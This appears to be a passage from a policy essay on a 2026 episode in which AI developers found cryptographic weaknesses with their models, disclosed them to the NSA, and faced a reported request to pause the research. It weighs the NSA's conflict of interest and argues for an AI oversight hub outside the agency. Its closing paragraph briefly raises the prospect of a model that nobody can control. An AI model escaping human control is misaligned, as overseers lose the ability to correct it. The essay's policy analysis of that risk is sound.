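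The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). One fear, VandeHei writes, was that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

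The joint statement did not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The NSA and two other federal offices told the public on 2 December that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Google and other large companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting the government's call to upgrade encryption (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

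The announcement caused a lot of confusion. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the agency in charge of civilian standards published one short statement that named no algorithms, and that the people who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. Outsiders had to guess, and one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers might be able to attack a widely used method called 256-bit elliptic curves. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems.

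On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Reuters had reported two days earlier that the agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI. It might also require security clearances for the most sensitive work.

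Company reporting worked well here. The developers found the problem in models that outsiders could not use, and told the government months before the public knew. Two of them found weaknesses separately, which made the warning more credible. But there was no published rule for when such a discovery should lead to a pause, so the NSA had to ask for one and the companies could decide whether to agree.

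The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy, and doubts that the process covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. This is a reason to put an AI hub outside the NSA, even though VandeHei thinks no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models. The hub could borrow the NSA's experts without letting the agency decide what the public is told.

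A claim of AGI would be harder to handle than the cryptographic weaknesses were. The government published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so it could tell everyone what to install. It has no replacement ready for the income tax, and no fix for a model that nobody can control. The companies and the NSA could also spend months discussing the cryptographic weaknesses, because these had always existed and were not getting worse.
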